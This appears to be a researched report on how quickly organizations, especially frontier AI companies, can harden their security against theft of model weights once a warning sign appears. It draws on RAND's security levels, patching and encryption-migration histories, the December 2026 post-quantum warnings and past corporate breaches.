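# How Quickly Large Organizations Can Raise Their Security

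## What raising security involves, and what a "harden on trigger" plan assumes

Security hardening means making an organization more difficult to steal from or sabotage. It covers computer networks, software, buildings, staff and suppliers, and individual tasks can take anywhere from an afternoon to years. The timing matters to companies that build advanced AI because several of them plan to add their strongest protections only once a model turns out to need them. Under such a plan, known as "harden on trigger", a company picks a warning sign (the trigger) in advance and commits to a stated level of security once the sign appears.

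Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can do much of the work of an AI researcher. A foreign government would gain a great deal by stealing it, and would need little more than the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, notes that GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running such a model cost under half a cent for about 750 words. The company's head of security can close accounts and delete stray copies of the weights the same day, but it takes longer to get a guarded building, hardware that physically caps how much data leaves it, and staff vetted by investigators. She needs to know when each will be ready, and to have some idea of whether a theft will happen before then.

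### The parts of a security posture

A company's security posture consists of the networks, software, hardware, buildings, people and suppliers that stand between a thief and its model weights on a given day. Securing them takes very different kinds of work. In October 2024, the AI company Anthropic used its Responsible Scaling Policy page (Anthropic, 2023) to list the controls it planned for its next level of protection. Access to model weights would be temporary and need a colleague's approval. Staff computers would come straight from vetted manufacturers and run only approved programs. The company would also scan every outside software package before use, sweep its offices for listening devices, sort employees into clearance levels and plant fake model weights as bait for intruders.

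An attacker needs only one way in. RAND counted 38 methods of stealing model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and warned that spending against one kind does not make up for a gap against another. The breach of LastPass, which makes password software, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. A company that has secured everything except its suppliers still lacks most of the protection it wants, because an attacker who can choose will go through a supplier. The upgrade therefore isn't complete until its last part is finished.

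### The stages of an upgrade

Somebody first has to notice the trigger, which for an AI company requires testing the model and agreeing on how to interpret the results. Somebody with authority then has to decide to act, knowing that it will cost money and slow down research. The quickest measures are containment, which limits the damage without changing how the systems are designed. The company disconnects systems, replaces passwords, deletes extra copies of the model's weights and revokes most people's access to the weights.

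A rebuild changes the design. Researchers who used to open the weight files directly would work through a narrow software interface that cannot output a copy, and engineers would have to rewrite tools that people use every day. The most extensive rebuilds require a new building, which an organization cannot improvise after a bad test result. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, with the computers split into separate partitions and with data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction.

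Then the company has to extend its coverage, the share of systems, accounts and staff that the new protection applies to. Better logins for the research team do little good while an old server still accepts a password. Finally, someone has to test the protection, preferably by trying to break in. For protection against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, RAND asked for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the design and the code. The team's findings may well send the engineers back to the rebuild, so in practice the stages overlap and some repeat.

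Hardening time runs from the trigger to the end of that check. Warning time starts at the same trigger and ends when the company needs the higher protection. The company can plan its hardening time, but its warning time depends partly on the thief.

### The critical path

Much of this work can happen at the same time, so adding up the time for every task overestimates the total. The finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. As an example with invented figures, suppose the company runs four tracks in parallel.

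| Track | Steps, in order | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Design new access system (1 month), move the weights behind it (3) | 4 months |
| People | Write vetting rules (1), vet the staff (5) | 6 months |
| Hardware | Order and wait for delivery (6), install (2) | 8 months |
| Building | Design (3), construct (9), obtain official approval (4) | 16 months |

A final test of the whole takes two months and cannot start until every track has finished. The hardening time is therefore

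max(4, 6, 8, 16) + 2 = 18 months.

Doubling the network team doesn't change the finish date. Taking four months off the building track saves four months, but taking ten months off saves only eight, because the hardware then becomes the slowest track. The example is also optimistic, since it assumes that no track has to wait for another. If the new machines can go only into the approved building, their installation starts in month 16 at the earliest and the total time rises to 20 months.

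Starting early saves the most time. If the company had designed and constructed the building before the trigger and needed only the approval, it would finish in ten months, and the hardware order would be its main worry. RAND gave similar advice. An organization should normally master one level of security before paying for the next, but if it must climb several levels within a few years, it should begin the slow measures from the higher levels in parallel. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, lists physical infrastructure, personnel security programmes and supply chain verification among the measures to plan for now. According to the report, the isolated facilities at the top level need specialized construction, accreditation and perhaps government coordination, which could take years.

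### What "complete" can mean

Suppose the company announces that it has completed its move to hardware security keys, small devices that employees must have in hand to log in. "Completed" could refer to any of four events spread over ten months. Management might have approved the plan in January, the login system might have started accepting keys in March, and every account might have started requiring one in September. In November, a hired team might have tried to get in without a key and failed.

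Some company rules draw these distinctions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. That version separated the design and implementation of the security programme from the "operating effectiveness" of its controls, which auditors would check on a sample. It also included attacks by expert testers. Read literally, though, the criterion required Anthropic to develop plans for such audits, so the company could have met it before any testing began. In a separate study of the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors, RAND also distinguished between setting security requirements and verifying that companies comply with them.

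Even a passed test shows resistance only to the people who did the testing. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. Each date in the following sections therefore comes with a note on whether it marks a plan, an installed tool, full coverage or tested resistance.

### Five levels of security

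How much protection an organization needs depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the classes with the attackers' budgets.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
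|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing prepared |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack tools |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have access instead |
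| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 people in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state powers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

Each budget covers a single operation and understates the resources a state brings to it. RAND pointed out that a state reuses tools it has already paid for, so one more theft costs it far less than developing the means from scratch. The top states can run more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, while the SL5 class covers the handful they care about most. The company in the example cannot know which class of operation its model will attract.

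The levels build on one another. RAND asked for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. From SL4 upward, the company can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centers. At SL5, all weights except those in production use sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

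The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is therefore least certain at the levels that a company worried about a state would need. RAND called the measures a benchmark rather than a standard and gave no timetable for reaching any level, though it said some of the work for SL5 may take years.

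### How frontier safety policies use the levels

A frontier safety policy is an AI company's published set of rules linking what its models can do to the protections they require. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company delays deployment or development until they are. Its main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A company could store such a model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

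According to METR, twelve companies had published policies by December 2025, of which eleven covered the security of model weights and eight included conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind took its security levels from RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for a model that gives significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, SL3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities. It stressed that the whole AI field would have to adopt SL4 in that last case. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company store or deploy a model past a threshold once the stricter safeguards were in place, and included provisions for when it could not put them in place immediately.

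These policies can affect how long hardening takes. METR's policy director, Painter (2025), reported in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that companies with such a policy hire more security staff than he thinks they otherwise would, because their leaders see that security might one day delay the next model. If he is right, some of the slow work starts before any trigger arrives.

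### Four assumptions

A "harden on trigger" plan works only if the company sees the trigger in time, acts on it, finishes the upgrade within the warning time, and has not already lost anything vital.

Detecting the trigger in time is a measurement problem. Carnegie Endowment recommends that companies leave a buffer by acting when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near, before it is plainly there. But buffers are hard to size. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a buffer of sixfold scaling, and in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer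 laboratory studies were so slow that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards while still in doubt. That seems the right choice for anyone short of time, though it means paying for some upgrades that later prove unnecessary.

Acting on the sign takes will and money. The Carnegie Endowment warns against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and suggests that early policies may include an escape clause for when a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. The cost alone could stop a small company. Someone told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean halting the work of an entire 30-person team. Larger companies can also change the commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic separated the measures it would take on its own from those it recommends to the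 whole industry, because the strongest ones might be impossible for a single company. It presented the change as realism, which is fair given RAND's view of SL5, but it also changed its promised response before the condition meant to trigger that response had been met.

Even a fast upgrade cannot undo an earlier theft, because a company cannot recall a copied file. According to RAND, the weights of one leading model, perhaps two, had leaked beyond recovery by 2024. Know-how is even harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that research insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that an employee can give one away in a short conversation. A thief with enough computing power and skill can then apply the insight to every later model. A company that fully secures its new weights on the day of the trigger may therefore have lost the know-how needed to produce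 them months earlier.

The trigger can even be the theft itself. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, imagined China stealing the weights of the leading US model in early 2027. The US government learns of the theft within a month, and a top-priority effort then takes about 12 months to bring the company from SL3 to SL5. These figures are a forecast, informed in part by polls of security professionals, not evidence of how long a real upgrade takes. But the order of events is plausible enough, and an upgrade that starts after the theft would not protect the stolen model, even if it finished on schedule.

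Past experience is most useful for testing the assumption that an upgrade fits within the warning time, though the evidence is uneven. Measurements across many organizations give the firmest numbers, mostly for modest changes such as installing a fix. Breached companies have made larger changes after a real trigger, but they usually write their own accounts of them. Government auditors are more independent, though the programmes they examine were seldom emergencies. Wartime and classified projects are closer to the AI case in urgency or in the kind of protection, but differ greatly in era and legal powers. Engineers have made estimates for the exact problem, including the SL5 Task Force's target for activating top-level protection, but an estimate is weaker evidence than a finished upgrade. The AI companies' own upgrades are the most direct evidence, but there are few of them, and the companies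 themselves supply most of the dates.

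## How fast many organizations install urgent fixes and replace encryption

When someone announces a serious flaw in widely used software, researchers can scan the internet and count the computers that still have it. Repeating the scan shows how fast thousands of organizations fix the flaw after the announcement. Each scan tests servers directly instead of relying on what organizations report, so a falling count means that organizations have made fixes that work. The scans cover only that one flaw and only machines that outsiders can reach.

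### Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014, the developers of OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption library, released a fix for Heartbleed, a bug that let strangers read a server's memory. That memory could hold passwords and the private key a website uses to prove its identity. After installing the fix, the operator therefore also had to generate a new private key and get a matching certificate, the digital document that a browser checks to confirm it has reached the right site. Then the operator had to revoke the old certificate, in case a thief had already copied the old key.

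*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had the Heartbleed flaw when it was disclosed. Two days later, when the researchers began regular scans, 11% still had it. The share fell to about 3% within two weeks, then barely changed over the next month and a half. None of the 100 most popular sites was still vulnerable after 48 hours.

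Organizations did much worse at replacing and revoking certificates than at installing the fix. Of the sites that were vulnerable at the first scan, only 10% replaced their certificates over the following month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, which made the new certificate pointless. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang et al., 2014) found that after three weeks, 73% of vulnerable certificates had not been reissued and 87% had not been revoked. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, even right after the announcement. Counting only installed fixes would have made the upgrade look nearly complete while most of the exposed keys were still in use.

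Durumeric and colleagues also tested why the last few percent were so slow. About three weeks after the announcement, they emailed the operators of some servers that were still vulnerable but not others, for comparison. Over the next eight days, 39.5% of the emailed group installed the fix, compared with 26.8% of the other group. So part of the delay came from people who hadn't heard about the flaw or didn't know they had it. This is encouraging for a company with full-time security staff, who would at least hear about the flaw.

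### Log4Shell

Learning about a flaw helps an organization less when nobody knows where the flawed software is. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep records of their activity. An attacker could take over a computer by getting it to record a particular line of text. *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (Wetter and Ringland, 2021) found that more than 35,000 packages in the main public Java library, about 8% of the total, depended on the flawed code. In over 80% of these, the flaw was more than one level down, in code they used only through other packages. The packages often had to be repaired in order, starting from the bottom, so many maintainers had to wait for other people's repairs. A week after the announcement, maintainers had repaired just under 5,000 of the packages.

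Users of the software started fast too. The security company Wiz and the consultancy EY found that, after ten days, organizations had fixed an average of 45% of their vulnerable cloud systems. Tenable, which sells scanning tools, reported in November 2022 that the share of machines with the flaw had dropped from about 10% to 2.5%. Yet 72% of organizations still had at least one vulnerable machine, and that figure matters more to a company worried about a determined thief. Tenable also found that 29% of vulnerable machines had been fully repaired and then acquired the flaw again, for instance because someone installed an old copy of a program.

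The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to investigate major incidents, concluded in July 2022 that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or longer. One cabinet department told the board that its staff had spent 33,000 hours responding to the vulnerability.

### Typical times for flaws under attack

Most urgent flaws don't make headlines as Heartbleed and Log4Shell did. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on data from companies that scan their customers' systems, found that organizations took about 55 days after a fix became available to repair half of the catalogue flaws on their systems. About 8% were still unfixed after a year.

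A little arithmetic shows how long that tail is. If organizations repaired the same fraction of the remaining flaws every day, and half were gone after 55 days, the share still open after *t* days would be

S(t) = 2^(−t/55),

which gives about 1% after a year. Verizon's figure is eight times that. The beginning doesn't fit the formula either, because little repair work happened in the first month, probably because many organizations install updates on a monthly schedule. The Heartbleed curve was steep at the start and then flat. For an ordinary urgent flaw, the curve is flat for some weeks before it drops, and flattens again at the end.

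In its 2025 report, Verizon looked separately at flaws in devices on the edge of a network, such as the gateways that let staff log in from home. Organizations completely repaired about 54% of these flaws during the year, with a median time of 32 days. That median presumably covers only the repaired flaws, and it would be much longer if it included the rest. For these devices, the median time between publication of a flaw and its mass exploitation was zero days.

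Deadlines seem to help. In November 2021 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to repair newly discovered catalogue flaws within a set time, normally two weeks. CISA reported in 2023 that agencies repaired catalogue flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. For *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), Bitsight scanned organizations around the world from outside, most of them under no such order. The median repair took 174 days for catalogue flaws and 621 days for others. Some of that gap must exist because known attacks attract attention even without a deadline. Bitsight's 174 days and Verizon's 55 differ too much for either to be quoted as the general patching time. Verizon's data come from organizations that already pay someone to look for flaws, and these are likely to be more careful than most.

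### How far one organization can beat the median

A median describes how quickly organizations fix a flaw when it competes with their other work, so it is a poor guide to how quickly one could act if its leaders dropped that work. The 100 most popular websites dealt with Heartbleed in two days, despite having larger and more complicated systems than the thousands of others that took weeks. Agencies can move faster still when they accept an interruption, as when CISA told them in December 2020 to disconnect SolarWinds software by noon the next day. An AI company that had just seen its trigger would be more like these examples than like the typical organization in Verizon's data, so it could reasonably plan to complete a single known fix in days.

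Log4Shell doesn't justify the same optimism about every security change. With more effort, a company can find flawed copies of software faster, but it can't install a fix before its supplier writes one. Scans also don't count the systems deep inside a network where an AI company would keep its model weights. Installing a patch is also one of the smallest security changes, since the program works as before and nobody outside the company has to do anything. Replacing a type of encryption is a much larger change, because two computers can use the new method only if both support it.

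### The retirement of SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, sign a certificate's fingerprint instead of the whole certificate. If someone can construct two certificates with the same fingerprint, an authority's signature on the harmless one is also valid on the other.

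In 2005 Wang, Yin and Yu showed that finding two files with the same SHA-1 hash would take about 2^69 steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the expected 2^80. That was still too many to carry out in practice, but it prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to tell federal agencies the next year to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010. NIST later extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Little changed on the public web until the browser makers got involved. Microsoft published a timetable for ending SHA-1 support in November 2013, and Google announced in September 2014 that Chrome would start to mark sites with long-lasting SHA-1 certificates as less secure. Industry rules barred certificate authorities from issuing new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Chrome dropped support in January 2017, and Microsoft's browsers followed that May.

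Four weeks after Chrome's change, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first pair of files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The web had therefore finished replacing SHA-1 roughly when it needed to, after almost 12 years of warning, though hardly anyone was working on it for most of that time. The 28 months between Google's announcement and Chrome's refusal are a better estimate of how long the work took, though they still included a good deal of waiting for old certificates to expire.

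Even that schedule needed exceptions. In February 2016 the payment company Worldpay discovered that some 10,000 card terminals could not accept the newer certificates, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, let an authority issue a few more SHA-1 certificates so that shops could keep taking cards. SHA-1 has lasted much longer outside the web. In 2022 NIST gave agencies until the end of 2030, 25 years after the attack, to remove it from their remaining systems.

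### The post-quantum migration before December 2026

The current replacement is bigger. Computers use two families of methods, RSA and elliptic curves, to agree on a secret key over an open line and to sign data so that others can check who sent it. Both rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Nobody has such a machine, but NIST published the first standards for "post-quantum" replacements in August 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

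NIST set a long timetable in its final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030, so organizations may keep using them but must accept the risk. It disallows them after 2035, with earlier federal milestones of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures, as EconoTimes reported in *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The earlier dates match those in an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) describe them as deadlines for high-value systems and say agencies have until 2035 for the rest. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports instead that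 the order moved the whole federal deadline to 2030. Matishak and Martin's account fits the NIST report better.

Some companies had already chosen to move faster. In March 2026, Google brought its recommended date for the migration forward to 2029 (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). Measured adoption of post-quantum key agreement, which is one half of the problem, was also further along than the official dates suggest. Cloudflare, a network company that carries traffic for a large share of websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the web requests it received from people rather than programs already used it.

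Post-quantum key exchange spread quickly because a few browser makers and network companies switched it on for everyone, and most website owners did nothing. It usually combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both. Signatures are harder to replace because every certificate authority, browser and server has to handle new, larger certificates. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) describes Merkle Tree Certificates, the design that Chrome will support for this purpose. Google was still testing them and expected authorities to offer them "very early next year", so site owners had no post-quantum certificates to install on the public web in December 2026.

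### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, three US bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement, the NSA (the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and protects the government's own), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that they and the companies had together concluded that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The three bodies did not name any company or algorithm.

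The same day, the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, the government's most sensitive classified and military networks, to accelerate their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The accompanying bulletin lists six steps, beginning with an inventory of the cryptography in use, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). Otto reported that operators must also modernize the infrastructure that issues and checks keys, identify equipment they can't update, and move web services to version 1.3 of the standard web encryption protocol, with approved settings. Matishak and Martin noted that operators must find and remove several cryptographic methods that the government does not approve for these systems, including some common on websites and in signed software. Where a system cannot yet use the new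 algorithms, larger versions of old ones, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, may serve as a stopgap.

The bulletin came 30 days before an existing deadline. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The rule is older than the AI discoveries and covers only new purchases, so meeting it would not mean that equipment already in use was safe, but it does stop the problem from growing. The NSA warned that buying vulnerable equipment now could lead to expensive hardware replacement later. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that some of these buyers may have to keep their equipment running for decades.

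Officials can consistently order a fast upgrade and say there is no immediate threat if the upgrade would take longer than the likely warning. There is also reason to hurry no matter when an attack becomes practical, because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can. An upgrade can't protect messages that have already been copied, just as it can't protect model weights that have already been stolen. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) gives the example of a classified message that would still be worth reading in ten years.

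Hours after the government's announcement, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed it. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the eight companies urged organizations to speed up the migration "as soon as possible" and offered help, but set no date. The next day, in *Hello, post-quantum cryptography*, Birchler (2026) quoted a version that also included Meta. Eddy (2026) counted nine companies in *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning*.

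NIST followed on the evening of 3 December, telling organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems (NIST, 2026). It said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also promised to soon replace its timetable for retiring the old algorithms, then 37 days old, with a faster one, as *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* reported (Soghoian, 2026).

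### What the AI companies had found

People confused two separate results that week. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to TechSpot, the attack beats existing methods only at key sizes much larger than those in use, and is considerably slower at current sizes. Independent cryptographers judged that it left online security intact. The NSA's warning concerned the other result, which the companies had reported only in private.

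On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a few more details in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

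Outsiders tried to work out the rest from the instructions. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, looked at the algorithms the NSA wanted operators to find. He concluded that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA and the larger curve P-384 might do for the time being. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA had specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA before any of this. Two days later he changed his mind, writing in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) that Google's new rule for Chrome supported Valsorda's reading. He also cited Mozilla, which described a significant advance against at least one widely used public-key system by non-quantum means.

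Others urged calm. Soghoian reported that Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the move a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. On 3 December, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, cited experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. The UK's cybersecurity officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The discovery is no longer in dispute, but the public does not know which algorithms it weakens, by how much, or how soon someone else might find it.

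### Chrome's 102 days

Google set the most demanding public deadline. On 3 December it announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve. Chrome users who visit a site with a certificate from such an authority will then see a full-page warning. Google gave 102 days' notice, whereas 28 months passed between its announcement about SHA-1 and Chrome's rejection of it.

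Hurst downloaded the certificates of every authority that Chrome trusts and measured how much would have to change. He found 340 authority certificates with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 companies in Chrome's programme. About 23% of the web's unexpired certificates depend on them (Google's figure is 25%).

| Company | Share of the web's unexpired certificates that depend on its P-256 keys | Elliptic-curve issuing certificates that use P-256 |
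|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 15.2% | 9 of 9 |
| Sectigo | 5.8% | 248 of 278 |
| SSL.com | 2.0% | 4 of 52 |
| Five others together | Under 0.1% | 76 of 166 |

SSL.com therefore has plenty of alternatives to issue from, while Google Trust Services has no elliptic-curve alternative and will have to use RSA or create new P-384 certificates. Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, explained that its engineers had chosen P-256 because it made web pages load faster. They expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and P-384 at about the same time, so the larger curve seemed to offer no benefit. Google has imposed most of the work on its own authority, in weeks when many operations teams normally avoid making changes, which suggests that it does not consider the risk distant.

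The schedule looks feasible. Three companies account for nearly all the affected certificates, so the work falls mostly to a few expert teams rather than millions of site owners. Nearly all of the certificates will expire before the deadline, and most owners will get a replacement at a routine renewal without noticing. By contrast, when Google began to retire SHA-1, an authority could issue a certificate that lasted up to five years. Years of work on shorter certificates and automatic renewal, done for other reasons, have since removed most of the delay from waiting for old certificates to expire.

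But the change is also much smaller than the post-quantum migration. Authorities will move from one old type of key to another, and Google calls the step interim. Chrome won't check the website's own key, which may still use P-256, and the rule doesn't cover private authorities that companies run for their internal systems. If everything goes to plan, Chrome's users will be fully covered on 15 March, but only against one weak type of key, and only when authorities use it.

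### The new dates and the cost of rushing

Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they were also bringing their own migrations forward, from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called the joint statement rare. The companies are hardening their security in response to a capability of AI models they built. As quick containment measures, they have already restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

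The date is still a plan, and it is at most seven months away. If the companies meet it, most of the time in their earlier schedule was slack that they could remove once they cared enough. That would be good news for "harden on trigger" plans, at least for changes whose replacement parts already exist, as they did here. NIST had published the standards more than two years earlier, and engineers had tested them on real traffic. The companies have not explained what "our own systems" covers or whether outsiders will check the result.

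| Date | What should happen | What meeting it would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems use quantum-resistant algorithms | Better purchases, with no change to existing equipment |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome rejects public certificates issued under P-256 authority keys | Full coverage for a narrow, interim change |
| End of June 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish migrating their own systems | Completion as the companies define it |
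| 2030 and 2031 | High-value federal systems use post-quantum key agreement, then signatures | Coverage of the most important systems |
| 2035 | NIST disallows the old algorithms | The end of approved use, unless NIST's new timetable brings it forward |

Large organizations with old equipment will find it harder to keep up. In Otto's report, Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor expected operators of critical infrastructure and others short of money and staff to struggle most. Soghoian worries about a repeat of the effort to fix the year 2000 date problem, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change to encryption costs more than a planned one and can take down important systems. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, asked organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and most others to take a measured approach. His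 advice is sensible as long as the weaknesses stay secret.

How long the discoveries will stay secret is the hardest thing to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. The trigger for hardening came before 2 December, since the companies had made their discoveries in "recent months" and told the government before anyone told the public. Without the dates of those discoveries, outsiders can measure the hardening time only from the announcement, which will make it look shorter than it was.

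## What Google, SolarWinds and Microsoft changed after they were breached

Finding intruders in its network gives a company a clear trigger for hardening, one it can usually date. Google, SolarWinds and Microsoft then made much larger changes than installing a fix, and they published enough to date at least part of the work. A US government board's review of one Microsoft breach and the federal records on SolarWinds help check the companies' own accounts.

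### Google and Operation Aurora

Google found attackers in its corporate network in mid-December 2009 and traced them to China. It announced the breach on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China* (Google, 2010). The attackers had stolen some of its intellectual property and had targeted at least 20 other large companies, in a campaign that became known as Operation Aurora. Google thought they mainly wanted the email of Chinese human rights activists. As far as it could tell, the attackers got into only two Gmail accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as when the accounts were created.

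They may have had larger aims too. CNCF's *Operation Aurora*, an entry in an open-source foundation's catalogue of attacks, notes that the attackers could have reached the systems where Google, Adobe and others kept their source code, and then copied the code or secretly changed it. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group also wanted to know which engineers wrote the login software and how companies managed the cryptographic keys behind users' login sessions.

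Google said in its announcement, without giving details, that it had already used what it learned to improve its infrastructure and architecture, so its first changes came within about four weeks. The same day, it began turning on encrypted connections for all Gmail users. Users had been able to turn these on themselves since 2008, so Google only had to change a default. Google offered two-step sign-in, which asks for a code as well as a password, to business customers in September 2010 and to everyone else in February 2011, but it protected only the people who chose to use it.

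Google also seems to have changed its employees' computers. At several of the breached companies, the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6. Dark Reading's *'Aurora' attacks out of China reportedly helped prompt OS changes at Google* relayed a Financial Times report, citing unnamed employees, that Google was moving its staff off Windows and that new employees could choose a Mac or a Linux machine. Google would not confirm the report.

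Google's deeper changes were to its login system, which it rebuilt to record each credential in a database when issuing it, wherever possible. Google can then detect a forged credential because it has no record of issuing it, even if the cryptographic signature is perfect. The Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Google also automated the replacement of its keys where it could, shortened the life of credentials that it doesn't check against the database, and protected these systems with hardware security keys. Through a programme called BeyondCorp, it moved to zero-trust networks, which check the user and device at every request. Google's case is good evidence that a capable company can make some improvements within a month, but the Board gave no dates for these deeper changes, so the case is weak evidence of how long they took.

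### SolarWinds and the tampered update

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. In 2019, attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's systems. They reached the build system, the computers that turn programmers' source code into a finished product. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attackers' software waited for an Orion build to start, then replaced one source file with a version containing a back door. Programmers who checked their own code would not have found the back door.

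SolarWinds then signed the tampered product and shipped it as a normal update. The signature made it look legitimate, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by beSpacific. In NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, the company's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, estimated that up to 18,000 customers had downloaded it between March and June 2020. He said the attackers had gone further with far fewer of them. MIT Technology Review (2021) reports that the targets included at least nine federal agencies and that the campaign was first discovered in November 2020.

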